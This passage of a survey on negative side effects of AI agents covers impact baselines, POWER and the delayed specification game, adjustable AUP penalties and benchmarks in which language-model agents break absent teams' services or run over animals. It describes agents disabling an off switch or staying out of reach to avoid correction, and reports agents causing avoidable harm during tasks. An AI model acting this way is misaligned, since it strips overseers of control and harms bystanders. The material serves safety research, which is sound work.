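| Lets the cat break a vase it could have caught | No harm | Harm |
| Doesn't buy the owner another vase | No harm | No harm |

In the second case, the vase would be broken by the end of the evening with or without the robot, so a comparison with doing nothing shows no harm. Beckers and colleagues' approach holds fixed the fact that the cat never touched the vase. Under that assumption, the vase would have stayed intact without the robot, so the robot caused the breakage. Most people would blame the robot, which supports this answer. But an owner deciding whether to keep the robot might reasonably care only about the difference it makes.

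In the last two cases, the robot withholds a benefit. If doing nothing is the default action, a robot that does nothing can never cause harm, even when it lets the vase fall. The definition based on default utility counts it as harm when the robot fails to protect what the owner already has, but not when it fails to give them something extra. This seems right for a robot whose job is to look after the house, but too strict for a delivery robot waiting at the door. A designer could adjust either definition, by making "catch the vase" the housekeeping robot's default action or by lowering the default utility for the delivery robot. But the designer would first have to decide what each robot owes the owner, because neither definition specifies this.

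### How bad a loss has to be to count as a catastrophe

Marklund and colleagues also use a comparison outcome, but to judge an agent's performance as a whole. They measure how far it falls from baseline value $V^{\varnothing}$ (no agent) towards orthogonal value $V^{\perp}$ (a very simple course of events unrelated to human preferences). For a number $\eta$ between 0 and 1, performance $V$ is $\eta$-catastrophic if

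$$V \le \eta\, V^{\perp} + (1 - \eta)\, V^{\varnothing}$$

In the gridworld example, the baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0. Performance of 3.9 or less is therefore 0.5-catastrophic, which means the agent has undone at least half of what made the situation better than an arbitrary one.

They reject two more familiar reference values. The best achievable value is unsuitable because an agent can fall short of it and still do a lot of good. The worst achievable value describes what a capable and malicious agent would bring about, whereas their concern is an agent that destroys things while pursuing something else. They illustrate this with a Minecraft designer who has a phobia of spiders and has spent a long time building a city. Filling the world with blocks at random would destroy the city, but it would almost certainly not create a city of giant spiders, the worst outcome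 for this designer.

They call a course of events "very simple" if a very short program can generate it. A program that fills a Minecraft world at random needs only 12 symbols in Python, not counting the parts common to all such programs. They argue informally that no program that short could generate a city anyone would want. The argument is plausible for ordinary programming languages, but they acknowledge that somebody could construct a language in which the best city has the shortest program.

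If doing nothing is the default, this baseline gives the same results as Richens and colleagues' definition for the vase and the cat, but not for the treatments. Both treatments raise overall survival from 50% to 80%, so neither counts as detrimental, even though the allergic reaction kills some patients. That may be acceptable in a definition of catastrophe, but it makes the definition unsuitable for deciding whether an agent has wronged a particular person.

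Marklund and colleagues say that by "catastrophic" they mean catastrophic from the designer's perspective. They compare a misaligned AI to people who cut down a rainforest without meaning to harm the animals in it. By their definition, though, cutting down the rainforest would be catastrophic only if the designer cared enough about the animals.

### What users say they will tolerate

Saisubramanian and colleagues classify negative side effects by seven properties, which help to determine what kind of remedy is suitable.

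| Property | Range | Example or consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Mild to safety-critical | A car that misses a construction worker's hand signals has to come off the road for redesign |
| Reversibility | Reversible or irreversible | Someone can repaint a marked wall, though perhaps not the robot that marked it |
| Avoidability | Avoidable or unavoidable | If every route has puddles, the car has to trade splashing against completing its journey |
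| Frequency | Common or rare | Pushing a box dirties a rug often only where rugs cover most of the floor |
| Stochasticity | Deterministic or probabilistic | A robot may slip and scratch a wall on some occasions only |
| Observability | Full, partial or none | A robot may see the scratch without knowing that anyone minds |
| Exclusivity | Prevents the task or not | Side effects that leave the task unharmed are harder to notice at design time |

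None of the seven properties is about who bears the side effect. A later formal definition by Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Ece Kamar separates the probability that a side effect occurs from the penalty for it, which can depend on the user's tolerance. A dirty rug can therefore matter much more in one house than in another.

Saisubramanian's *Challenges and Directions in Avoiding Negative Side Effects* describes a study of that tolerance on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. The researchers recruited 500 people for a preliminary questionnaire, invited 300 to take two further surveys, and obtained 183 valid responses to each. One survey concerned a robot that sprays water on the wall while cleaning the floor, and the other a self-driving car that drives fast through potholes and brakes sharply at stop signs.

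Respondents were willing to tolerate mild to moderate side effects, but wanted the system to minimise them. They were generally willing to help by giving feedback, marking out areas where the system could operate safely or rearranging the surroundings. They were also generally willing to accept a less efficient system, such as a car that takes a longer route to avoid bumps. They were more positive about lower efficiency in the car than in the cleaning robot, which Saisubramanian attributes to human drivers making the same trade-off.

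The survey supports letting users choose how much efficiency to give up. In Saisubramanian's method, they do this by setting a number called the slack. If the best route has a cost of 10 and the slack is 5, the agent can look for the route with the fewest side effects among those that cost up to 15. But the side effects in the survey, such as a wet wall or an uncomfortable ride, mainly affect the user. A pedestrian splashed by the car had no part in the survey. If the only dry route costs 16, the car will go through the puddle, however much the pedestrian minds. The researchers restrict the method to side effects that aren't safety-critical, which limits the damage but doesn't give the pedestrian any say.

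### Weighing one person against another

Counting blocked goals equally can still favour one animal's interests over another's. The beaver has two goals on the list and the raccoon has one, so if the truck could keep open either both of the beaver's goals or the raccoon's fountain, equal weights would favour the beaver merely because somebody described its wishes as two goals.

The same problem arises with value functions. *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent whose shortest path crosses Alice's garden. A traveller loses 1 point per step, and Alice loses 20 if someone walks on her flowers. If the agent gives Alice's loss no weight, it tramples the flowers. With a weight of 1, it goes round the garden. With a weight of 10, it gives up 50 points to build a fence, which protects Alice but has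 a negative side effect on another traveller, Bob, who must now take the longer path too. If Bob would otherwise cross the garden once, the fence is worthwhile only if Alice's weight is above 2.5, or somewhat higher if the agent also counts Bob's extra steps.

The agent would behave the same way if Alice's weight were 1 and all her losses were ten times as large. Only the product of weight and loss matters, so the formula doesn't separate how much Alice suffers from how seriously the designer takes her suffering. *Be Considerate* acknowledges that different agents' rewards may be on very different scales and that coefficients to correct for this may be hard to find.

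Alamdari and colleagues list several ways for the agent to divide its concern among people. It could maximise the prospects of whoever is worst off, give larger coefficients to people with lower expected returns, or combine a group's preferences by vote. The first two require comparing one person's level of wellbeing with another's. Voting can work from rankings alone, but someone has to decide who votes and on which outcomes.

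A rule that the agent must leave nobody worse off comes closest to avoiding such comparisons, since it requires comparing each person's situation only with their own earlier situation. It would rule out the fence because the fence leaves Bob worse off. It would also stop the agent from moving the doll closer to five players if a sixth then had to walk one step further, so it favours whoever benefits from the present arrangement. The rule also protects only those the designer includes, so a truck that followed it could still cover the raccoon's path with oil if the designer had left the raccoon out.

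## Side effects as value lost under an objective not yet known

A designer who can't decide in advance whose losses matter, or how much, is uncertain about the objective itself. Turner and colleagues (2022) base a criterion on this uncertainty. They define negative side effects in terms of the true reward function, which the agent doesn't know, so their criterion is how well the agent would do on average if it had to act now and learned the function only later.

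### The delayed specification game

Their model is a kind of assistance game, in which a human and an AI assistant share one reward function but only the human knows it, so the assistant has to learn it (*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, 2024). The assistant usually learns gradually. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), for example, a robot updates its beliefs about the goal after every action the human takes.

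Turner and colleagues leave out this gradual learning. In their "delayed specification game", the designer does nothing for a while and then communicates the whole reward function in a single step.

| Part of the game | What it is | Notation |
|---|---|---|
| True reward function | The designer's real objective, which gives a number for each state and which the assistant can't see | $R$ |
| Prior | The probability of each possible reward function, which both players know | $D$ |
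| Average reward | The reward for a state, averaged over the prior | $\bar R(s)$ |
| Time of revelation | The random step at which the assistant learns $R$ | $t$ |
| Prefix policy | The assistant's rule for acting until then | $\pi$ |

Both players see the state of the world, and the designer's message doesn't change it. The time of revelation doesn't depend on the assistant's actions. Once the assistant knows $R$, it should follow the best policy for $R$, so only the prefix policy remains to be chosen. The best prefix policy maximises the expected discounted reward under the true reward function, averaged over the prior and the time of revelation.

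The same structure fits situations that have nothing to do with damage. Turner and colleagues give the example of an Uber driver with no passenger who drives to a place from which they could quickly pick up many likely customers. The next customer's route is the objective the driver doesn't know yet.

### Reward now and POWER later

POWER is the agent's average ability to achieve the goals in the prior. In capitals, it is a technical term with this definition:

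$$\text{POWER}_D(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\ \mathbb{E}_{R \sim D}\left[V_R^{*}(s) - R(s)\right]$$

The formula takes the best attainable value under each possible reward function and subtracts the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer change. The fraction in front rescales the result so that POWER lies between 0 and 1 if the rewards do. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, connects the definition to the everyday sense of the word, in which money is power because it helps with many goals, and a person in restraints has little power because most goals become harder to pursue. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cautions that POWER is an average of attainable values, not a count of the states the agent can reach.

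Suppose the designer of the robot in the eight-state vase world has one of two objectives. With probability $q$, the true reward is 1 for every step when the vase is intact. Otherwise, it is 1 for every step when the robot is at position 4. At position 2 with the vase intact, the robot's POWER is 1, because from the next step on it could collect the full reward under either objective. If it rushes, its POWER falls to $1-q$, because it can no longer earn anything under the vase objective.

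The paper's Theorem 2.7 splits the value of a prefix policy into two parts. After multiplication by $1-\gamma$, the expected value is

$$(1-\gamma)\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=0}^{t} \gamma^{i} \bar R(s_i)\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{t+1}\, \text{POWER}_D(s_t)\right]$$

The proof divides the assistant's future at step $t$, when the assistant learns the objective. Before then, it can't adapt its behaviour to the true reward function, so its expected reward depends only on the average reward $\bar R$. Afterwards, it acts optimally for whichever objective it has learned and obtains $V_R^{*}$, which measures its ability to serve that objective.

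The assistant should consider only POWER if the average reward is the same in every state, and only average reward if POWER is the same in every state. As the expected wait grows without limit, it should also maximise only average reward, because what it could do after learning the objective no longer matters.

### Rushing past the vase under two possible objectives

From position 2, rushing is worth 1 under the vase objective, for the one step before the vase breaks, and 9 under the other. Walking is worth 10 under the vase objective and 8.1 under the other. The robot should therefore rush if

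$$q + 9(1-q) > 10q + 8.1(1-q)$$

which is true only when $q$ is below 1/11. By rushing, the robot gains 0.9 if the designer wants it at position 4 and loses 9 if the designer wants the vase. The first objective must therefore be more than ten times as likely as the second.

The table divides these values into the two parts of the theorem, assuming that the robot learns the objective after one step.

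| $q$ | Plan | Reward up to revelation | Ability afterwards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Rush | 0.0905 | 0.7695 | 0.8600 |
| 0.05 | Walk | 0.0095 | 0.8100 | 0.8195 |
| 0.2 | Rush | 0.0920 | 0.6480 | 0.7400 |
| 0.2 | Walk | 0.0380 | 0.8100 | 0.8480 |

If the robot learns the objective later, some of the value moves from the second part to the first, but the totals don't change. Learning the objective doesn't help a robot that has already rushed, because it can't repair the vase. A robot that is walking has no reason to change its plan, because continuing to position 4 is best under one objective and harmless under the other. Waiting at position 2 to learn the objective doesn't help either, since the robot would reach position 4 no earlier than by walking.

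The robot could therefore ignore the revelation and maximise average reward. The threshold is the same as in the original vase example, where walking was better if the owner cared more than a tenth as much about the vase as about having the robot in place. This is because the vase objective is a tenth as likely as the other when $q$ is 1/11.

### A fixed chance of learning the objective

In general, the assistant might need to keep track of how long it has waited. Theorem 2.9 covers the simpler case in which it has the same probability $p$ of learning the objective at every step. An optimal prefix policy is then an optimal policy for an ordinary Markov decision process with this reward and discount factor:

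$$R'(s) = (1-p)\,\bar R(s) + p\ \mathbb{E}_{R \sim D}\left[V_R^{*}(s)\right], \qquad \gamma' = (1-p)\gamma$$

If the probability $p$ of correction is the same at every step, how long the assistant has already waited doesn't affect how much longer it should expect to wait, so the same rule can apply at every step. Turner and colleagues recommend this assumption when the designer knows only the average wait. For example, if the designer expects to correct the assistant after 20 steps, $p$ should be 1/20.

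The theorem also makes the problem easier to solve, because efficient methods exist for ordinary Markov decision processes, whereas decision problems with hidden information are very hard in general. Solving it still requires computing the best attainable value for every reward function in the prior, or for a large enough sample of them.

In the vase world, $p$ cancels out. Under the new reward, rushing is worth $10(1-q)$ and walking is worth $9+q$, leaving aside a common factor and the reward for the starting state. The two are equal at $q = 1/11$, as before.

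The time at which the robot learns the objective matters when waiting keeps an option open but loses some value. Suppose the vase fills the doorway to position 4, so the robot can get there only by breaking it. The robot can go through immediately, or wait at position 2 until it learns what the designer wants.

| When the robot learns the objective | Rushing is best if $q$ is below |
|---|---|
| After one step, for certain | 1/11, or about 0.09 |
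| With probability 0.5 at each step | 2/13, or about 0.15 |
| With probability 0.1 at each step | 10/29, or about 0.34 |
| Never | 1/2 |

The longer the robot expects to wait before learning the objective, the more willing it should be to break the vase. If it will never learn the objective, it should act on whichever objective is more likely.

The delayed game also avoids a difficulty with definitions based on purpose, as the doorway case shows. Under Ashton's definition, the broken vase would not be a side effect, because breaking it was a means of getting through the door. In the delayed game, the loss counts the same whether the robot broke the vase by accident or deliberately. The damage to the neighbour's door, which the kitchen robot forced to get eggs, also counts, provided the prior includes objectives for which the door matters.

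### How the solutions resemble AUP and future tasks

Turner and colleagues also write the solution in a form that looks like an impact penalty. If $s_i^{\varnothing}$ is the state the world would have reached after $i$ steps of a default policy, such as doing nothing, the reward in a world without randomness is

$$\bar R(s_i) - \frac{p}{1-p}\ \mathbb{E}_{R \sim D}\left[V_R^{*}(s_i^{\varnothing}) - V_R^{*}(s_i)\right]$$

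As in AUP, there is a strength parameter and an average change in what the agent could achieve, but the average reward $\bar R$ takes the place of the task reward. AUP could fit this description exactly only if its auxiliary rewards averaged out to the task reward, as if each were the stated objective plus random errors. Completely random rewards don't average out to the task reward, because their average is the same in every state.

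AUP also penalises gains, whereas the game's formula rewards them. Both use doing nothing as a baseline, but in the game the choice of baseline doesn't affect how plans rank. The baseline term depends only on the default policy, not on what the agent does, so changing it shifts every plan's score by the same amount. The game therefore can't be used to decide which baseline a penalty should use.

The strength of the penalty, however, does follow from the game. Naiff and Goel compared choosing a penalty's strength to balancing risk against return in finance, and considered it an open problem even if the penalty itself is correct. In the game, the strength is $p/(1-p)$, the odds that the agent learns the true objective at any given step. These odds approach 0 as $p$ does, so a later correction justifies less caution about keeping options open. The doorway example agrees with this, as does the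 result about very long waits in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*. But that paper mistakenly claims that the odds grow without limit as $p$ approaches 0, and concludes that AUP becomes more conservative when correction will come later.

The future-task reward is closer to the game. It assumes that a new task arrives with probability $1-\gamma$ at each step and that all goal states are equally likely. Krakovna and colleagues expected such simple goals to cover many complicated ones, since a robot that has broken neither of two vases can also do a task that needs both vases. Turner and colleagues describe the future-task reward as approximately a special case of Theorem 2.9, but Krakovna and colleagues keep the current task separate from the future ones and let the designer choose how much the future tasks count.

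The delayed game also lacks their filter against interference, so an assistant in the sushi restaurant might take the dish off the belt because leaving the sushi uneaten keeps more objectives achievable. The designer could prevent this by choosing a prior that gives enough weight to objectives in which the customer gets the meal, but would have to think of those objectives first.

### Scoring agents on objectives they haven't seen

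Turner and colleagues turned the criterion into a delayed specification score. The score is the reward an agent earns under the true objective in the first ten steps, plus the best value it can still attain from the state it has reached. They used it to compare an AUP agent with one that followed the optimal policy for the stated reward. They ran both agents in the gridworlds with the crate and the pacing person, where they could calculate attainable values exactly.

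The AUP agent used 20 random auxiliary rewards, a penalty strength of 0.01 and a discount factor of 0.996. The researchers then scored both agents on objectives that neither had seen during training:

- 1,000 random objectives, each giving every state a number between 0 and 1
- the intended objective, with a reward of 1 for being at the goal and a penalty of 2 for the side effect
- the inverse of the intended objective, which penalises being at the goal and rewards the side effect

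The table gives the AUP agent's score minus the ordinary agent's.

| Objectives | Crate | Pacing person |
|---|---|---|
| Random: share on which AUP did better | 78% | 49% |
| Random: average advantage | 15.59 | 1.22 |
| Random: median advantage | 10.27 | −0.03 |
| Intended objective | 472 | 495 |
| Inverse objective | −2 | −20 |

Turner and colleagues weren't surprised by the large advantages on the intended objective, because they had designed AUP to pass these tests. The size of the advantages also depends on the penalty they chose for the side effect. A penalty of 2 at every step forever adds up to 500 at this discount factor, so the advantages are close to the total penalty for one permanent side effect.

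The result for the inverse objective is more informative. An agent that has left the crate alone can still push it into the corner once it learns that somebody wants it there, losing only the reward from the first few steps, whereas an agent that has wedged the crate can't free it. In the crate world, the AUP agent would have the better average score unless the inverse objective were about 236 times as likely as the intended one. In the world with the pacing person, it would have to be about 25 times as likely.

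The random objectives produced a less favourable result. In the world with the pacing person, the AUP agent did slightly worse than the ordinary agent more often than it did better, and Turner and colleagues were unsure why the results differed between the two worlds. Its average advantage was still positive because it occasionally did much better. Under this prior, the score barely distinguishes an agent that avoids a person from one that walks into them, which is a serious weakness if designers want to use random objectives in place of knowledge about what people value.

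The experiments also don't show how close AUP comes to the best possible prefix policy, since they compare only two agents. The score also reflects delay as well as side effects. A robot that waits one step at position 2 before walking to position 4 damages nothing, but it scores lower than one that sets off at once, because it reaches the goal later.

### Who supplies the prior

Someone has to choose $D$ before calculating POWER or the score. If the designer of the vase robot never thinks about vases, the prior gives the vase objective a probability of 0, and the best prefix policy is to rush. An agent that solves the game with this prior will break the vase, which is still a negative side effect by the original definition if the owner values it.

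A completely neutral prior doesn't solve the problem. If each of the eight states is equally likely to be the one the designer wants, the average reward is the same everywhere, so the robot should maximise only its POWER. It has the most POWER at position 2 with the vase intact, so it should stay there until it learns the objective, which protects the vase but leaves the task undone. To get the robot to position 4, the designer has to give the stated task extra weight in the prior, and that weight again determines how much damage is acceptable.

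To get a better prior, Krakovna and colleagues proposed learning the distribution of future tasks from human feedback. They also discuss inverse reward design, which considers every reward function consistent with the stated one in the environment where the agent trained. If that environment had no vases, reward functions that value vases would remain possible, which is an advantage over a prior that leaves them out, but the method still has to assign them probabilities. According to Krakovna and colleagues, the agent then avoids risk, and so avoids beneficial new situations as well as harmful ones.

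Heitzig and Potham suggest using the general knowledge of human goals that large language models already contain. They argue that this would mainly require statistical data, not information about each person's goals. Such data should help with common concerns like furniture and privacy. It is less likely to yield an accurate probability for rare objectives, which matter a great deal when the potential loss is large.

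Turner and colleagues hope that the choice of prior matters little for existing penalties. Their results support this better for the crate than for the pacing person.

### When the designer can't get through

The theorems assume that the designer's message always arrives and that the assistant can't affect when it arrives. Turner and colleagues point out that in a shared environment, an agent may prevent people from correcting it so that it can keep pursuing its current objective. It may also wander too far away for anyone to reach it easily.

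Within the game, an assistant uncertain of its objective has an incentive to receive the message, because knowing the true objective can only help it earn more reward. But the reward in Theorem 2.9 treats $p$ as a constant, and an agent trained on it may behave differently if that assumption is false. The agent gets the same credit for its ability to serve other objectives wherever it goes. If it enters a cellar without radio reception, its reward doesn't fall, even though nobody can tell it there which objective is correct.

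A designer could make $p$ depend on the state, which would give the agent a reason to stay within reach. This would also require an accurate model of how the agent's actions affect communication. In a harder version of the game, the players may not see the same things. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* studies assistants that can interfere with what the human observes, and uses an experimental model to examine the trade-offs they face. The delayed game excludes this problem by letting both players see the full state.

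Shutdown is a further complication in the delayed game, where the designer can communicate only by stating the full reward function, so pressing the off switch gives the agent no evidence about its objective. *The Oversight Game* (2025) explains that in the off-switch game, an earlier model of correction, the agent lets the human intervene only because it is uncertain about its objective and treats the human's decision to press the switch as evidence about it. This reasoning is fragile even in the off-switch game, since later work found that private information can lead an agent with the right goals to resist shutdown.

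The separate off-switch objective in Nayebi's design doesn't rely on uncertainty, so it protects more directly if somebody can correctly define what counts as a working switch.

### An agent that gains too much POWER

Under the second part of Theorem 2.7, an agent earns reward for increasing its POWER as well as for preserving it. This makes sense if the agent will certainly accept the designer's eventual instructions, because an assistant with more tools, money and access to rooms could serve a wider range of objectives. If it will not accept them, the same resources make it more dangerous.

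Suppose someone is about to switch off the robot at position 2 while the vase is intact. Once off, the robot would still earn the full reward if the designer's objective turned out to be keeping the vase intact, but it could never reach position 4, so its POWER would fall from 1 to $q$. With $q$ at 0.2, the robot would do much better by disabling the switch first, unless the prior also included objectives under which the designer wants it off. AUP with rollouts would penalise disabling the switch.

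*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* proves that in a range of environments where someone can shut the agent down, most reward functions have optimal policies that avoid shutdown. *The Veto Variable* notes that these theorems concern distributions of goals, so they show that the incentive to avoid shutdown is typical, not that every goal produces it.

Turner and colleagues warn that maximising its own POWER may be a bad idea for an agent in some environments. The delayed game is therefore better for comparing agents with limited opportunities to gain influence than for direct use as the objective of a very capable agent.

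### People other than the designer

The true reward function belongs to the designer, so harm to anyone else counts only if the prior includes objectives on which it matters.

Even a considerate prior can miss some harm, because POWER, like AUP, depends on what the agent itself can still do. Suppose the tall robot has left a screwdriver on the high shelf. If the true objective turns out to be that the people in the house have the screwdriver, the robot can take it down once it learns this, so it loses attainable value only through the delay. But if the owner sells the robot in the meantime, the screwdriver stays on the shelf. The POWER calculation misses this harm because it assumes that the robot will always be available to take the screwdriver down.

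*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) similarly objects that future tasks and AUP protect the agent's own options instead of those of the people it might harm. It proposes requiring that an action be acceptable to those it affects, and letting the agent pursue its own objective only within that limit. Saisubramanian's slack method instead puts the task first.

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* still averages over many possible goals but measures people's long-term power instead of the agent's. This measure would count the screwdriver on the high shelf as a loss. It would also remove the direct reward for increasing the agent's own POWER, although the agent might still gather resources to help people.

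### What later research has taken up

Turner and colleagues left it to later researchers to prove when AUP, or an improved version of it, solves a delayed specification game, and to estimate the score in larger environments such as SafeLife, where exact calculation isn't feasible.

Later papers have developed parts of the approach separately. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* builds on AUP, but its guarantees are about how often violations occur, not how much value the agent loses under an unknown objective.

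*AssistanceZero* (2025) addresses the size of the prior. Earlier experiments with assistance games used about ten or fewer possible reward functions, in small gridworlds with unrealistic goals. The paper trained an assistant in the building game Minecraft with about $10^{400}$ possible goals. This is encouraging for applying the delayed game outside toy worlds, but the Minecraft assistant could infer the goal by watching the human play, which an assistant in the delayed game cannot do before choosing its actions.

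## Side effects of agents that use software tools

A language model that works through software tools can edit files, send messages, place orders and call online services. Relative reachability can't be calculated for a company's computers, because nobody can list all their possible states. For every action, AUP would need an estimate of how well the agent could still pursue each auxiliary goal.

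What counts as a no-op is also less clear. An agent that does nothing leaves a waiting customer without an answer, and one that stops halfway through moving a database may leave it unusable. Declining the task, asking the user and making a smaller change could all count as doing nothing, but they have different consequences.

### AUP with arbitrary scores and an adjustable strength

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* keeps AUP's comparison with a baseline action but no longer requires Q-values. Any function that gives a number to an action in a given state will do, such as a hand-written rule or a small language model's rating of how risky the action looks. With scoring functions $q_1, \dots, q_N$ and a baseline action $a_0$, the penalty is

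$$\Delta(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left| q_i(s,a) - q_i(s,a_0) \right|$$

The agent considers a short list of candidate actions and picks the one with the highest $U(s,a) - \lambda\,\Delta(s,a)$, where $U$ is its own estimate of how useful the action is. Ties go to the baseline, which can differ from one state to the next. The baseline might be to ask the user, or to take whichever candidate does least harm on some known measure. The designer therefore needs a safe action for every situation, but not a universal no-op.

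The new scores also change what the penalty measures. AUP's Q-values describe what the agent could still achieve, but a rating of riskiness may be unrelated to lost options.

The second change is to the strength parameter, which the system adjusts after every action:

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta\,(\ell_t - \alpha)$$

The loss $\ell_t$, between 0 and 1, measures how bad the last action was. The target $\alpha$ is the average loss the designer will accept, and $\eta$ sets the size of each adjustment. The penalty becomes stronger after harm and weaker after safe actions.

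Suppose an agent repeatedly tidies a shared folder. Each time, it can delete old files or take the baseline action of asking their owner first. Deleting is worth 1 more to the agent than asking, and two scoring functions each rate the two actions 1 apart, so the penalty for deleting is $2\lambda$. The agent therefore asks whenever $\lambda$ is at least 0.5. Suppose also that every deletion causes a loss of 1, the target is 0.1, $\eta$ is 0.1 and $\lambda$ starts at 0. Each deletion then raises $\lambda$ by 0.09, and each time the agent asks, $\lambda$ falls by 0.01.

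The agent deletes files in its first six decisions, which brings $\lambda$ to 0.54. It asks in the next five, which lowers $\lambda$ to 0.49, and then deletes again. From then on it deletes files once in every ten decisions. Over the first 100 decisions it deletes files 15 times.

### The guarantee and its conditions

The paper's main theorem limits how much harm the agent can do on average. If $L_n$ is the total loss over the first $n$ decisions, then

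$$\frac{L_n}{n} \le \alpha + \frac{1}{n}\left(1 + \frac{\bar\lambda - \lambda_0}{\eta}\right)$$

Here $\bar\lambda$ is the strength at which the agent always chooses the baseline, which is 0.5 for the shared folder. After 100 decisions the limit is $0.1 + 6/100$, or 16%, just above the 15% in the example. The proof works because only losses can raise $\lambda$. Once $\lambda$ reaches $\bar\lambda$, the agent causes no more losses until $\lambda$ falls below $\bar\lambda$, so $\lambda$ can never rise far above that level. The result holds for any sequence of situations, even one chosen by an adversary.

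The guarantee limits how often harm occurs, but it doesn't rule out any particular harmful action. In the example, safe decisions weaken the penalty until the agent deletes files again. Such deletions may be acceptable if they are minor mistakes, but not if one in a hundred destroys the only copy of a company's accounts. The paper acknowledges that the method is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes.

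The theorem assumes that there are finitely many states and actions, that the baseline never causes a loss and that every other candidate action has a penalty above zero. If the scoring functions give a harmful action the same scores as the baseline, no value of $\lambda$ will stop it. If the scores differ only slightly, $\lambda$ must be very high, and it may then also suppress useful actions whose scores differ from the baseline's. In one of the paper's coding experiments, four choices of baseline action all kept the rate of harm within 1.1 percentage points of the target.

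Somebody must also observe the loss. A delay of up to $D$ decisions in observing it adds only $D/n$ to the limit. Errors tend to average out if they are random, but not if they are consistent. If nobody notices that a file is gone, the system records a loss of 0 and weakens the penalty, so the agent becomes less careful after causing harm.

The designer's loss function determines what counts as a side effect, so the theorem doesn't depend on a particular definition. One experiment used MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventure games with a scheme for labelling 13 kinds of unethical act, such as stealing and deception. A language model rated the usefulness of about five available actions at each step. Five scoring functions, all based on a smaller model, rated the actions for harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust.

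The baseline was the action with the fewest violations, and only violations beyond that number counted as a loss. The baseline was therefore safe by definition, and harm that no available action could avoid didn't count. This is close to Krakovna's definition of a side effect as an unnecessary disruption, applied to one decision at a time. The table gives averages over ten runs of 100 steps in one game.

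| Target | Violations | Reward in the game |
|---|---|---|
| Always take the baseline action | 0% | 35.0 |
| 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |

With a target of 15%, the agent committed about 40% fewer violations than without a penalty and earned about the same reward. It exceeded the strictest target, which the paper attributes to the small number of steps. A language model counted the violations, so these figures depend on the accuracy of its labels.

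### Harm to teams that are absent

*The Helpful Agent Problem* defines a change as harming someone other than its intended beneficiary if it lowers that party's reward compared with the state just before the change. This applies regardless of whether the agent meant to cause the harm or needed to.

In the experiments, two agents worked on separate tasks in a shared code repository where each owned some of the files. One agent needed a change to a file the other owned. The reviewer who normally made such changes had stopped responding, but the file's owner could make the change as a favour. In the "trap" tasks, the obvious change broke a service belonging to a team with no agent present. For example, an agent might need to fetch 1,000 records per request when the shared limit was 100. Raising the limit for everyone broke the other team's service, but adding a separate limit for that agent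 did not.

Every trap had a safe solution of this kind, so the harm was also unnecessary in Krakovna's sense. The tests the agents could run still passed after a harmful change. The researchers detected the harm with hidden tests for the absent teams, and counted a favour as harmful only if undoing it made those tests pass again. Across four models, 43.7% of completed favours in trap tasks caused harm, but the rate was at most 1.4% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 25% to 75% for the other three.

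The researchers then tried a penalty with one model, GPT-6 Luna. Both agents lost 10 points for every failed test that belonged to an absent team. Two other versions had no penalty but used the automatic check mentioned earlier, which reported the failures before the next task. Each version covered 200 trap tasks. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Version | Favours | Harmful favours | Safe favours | Harmful share |
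|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty or feedback | 155 | 68 | 87 | 43.9% |
| Penalty | 141 | 34 | 107 | 24.1% |
| Feedback listing the files | 165 | 42 | 123 | 25.5% |
| Feedback identifying the code | 174 | 36 | 138 | 20.7% |

The penalty halved the number of harmful favours. Agents granted fewer favours overall but more safe ones, so the penalty mainly made help safer. It sometimes discouraged harmless help, though. In one task, the owner would have safely extended the storage period for one service's logs, but under the penalty it approved the proposal without making the change. The more precise feedback led to two more harmful favours than the penalty, but also to 31 more safe ones.

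The comparison did not cleanly separate punishing agents from informing them. The penalty version also told agents how many of the absent teams' tests had failed, and the feedback versions instructed them to take reported failures into account. The repository was reset after each task, so agents could learn from broken services without leaving them broken, whereas a working company would bear the consequences of the first failure.

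Agents told to make only the changes their own task needed did no favours for other agents. The owners still completed their own tasks, but the agents that needed help completed none of theirs. An impact penalty that is too strong has a similar effect.

### Paying to avoid an animal

Agents also cause harm that they can easily foresee. In *HarvestBench*, Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models would use extra fuel to avoid such harm. Nine models each drove two simulated tractors bringing in a corn harvest. The stated goal did not mention the animals in the pasture. When an animal stood in the way, the model could drive over it without using extra fuel, swerve, which usually took 2 units of fuel, or leave the pasture, which took more.

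The study treats a side effect as harm that the goal leaves out and that the agent can avoid by doing its task somewhat less well. This makes "unnecessary" a matter of degree, as it was for the vase robot, which could save the vase by arriving one step later. The largest loss in performance an agent will accept plays the same role as the size of an impact penalty, because both set how much of the task the agent will give up to avoid harm.

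The tractors carried enough fuel to complete the harvest without hitting anything. Hitting a rock carried a penalty of 10 units, and every model avoided at least 99% of the rocks, so the models understood the controls. Each model played 30 shifts and was told that its team would be scored partly on its morality, but not what that included. GPT-5.6 Terra drove over animals in 3 of 712 encounters (0.4%) and brought in more of its own corn than any other model. GPT-4o mini drove over animals in 162 of 164 encounters (98.8%).

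The results depended heavily on the instructions. When the instructions mentioned morality, five of the six reasoning models that the researchers could compare killed animals in fewer than 6% of encounters. Without that mention, all six killed them in at least 84%. Adding four points about how the tractor worked raised the rate from 3% to 18% for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 4% to 39% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, while an irrelevant passage of the same length had no such effect. When the instructions said that the treatment of animals would be scored, the two models tested killed them in fewer than 1% of encounters. Naming a side effect in the instructions therefore works well, but only for side effects that designers anticipate.

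The amount of fuel needed to swerve also mattered, though less consistently. Sonnet 5 hit 17% of the animals when swerving took 1 unit of fuel and 38.7% when it took 8. Terra still avoided about 95% when swerving took the most fuel. Some models hit animals even when the detour took no extra fuel, so fuel use doesn't fully explain their choices.

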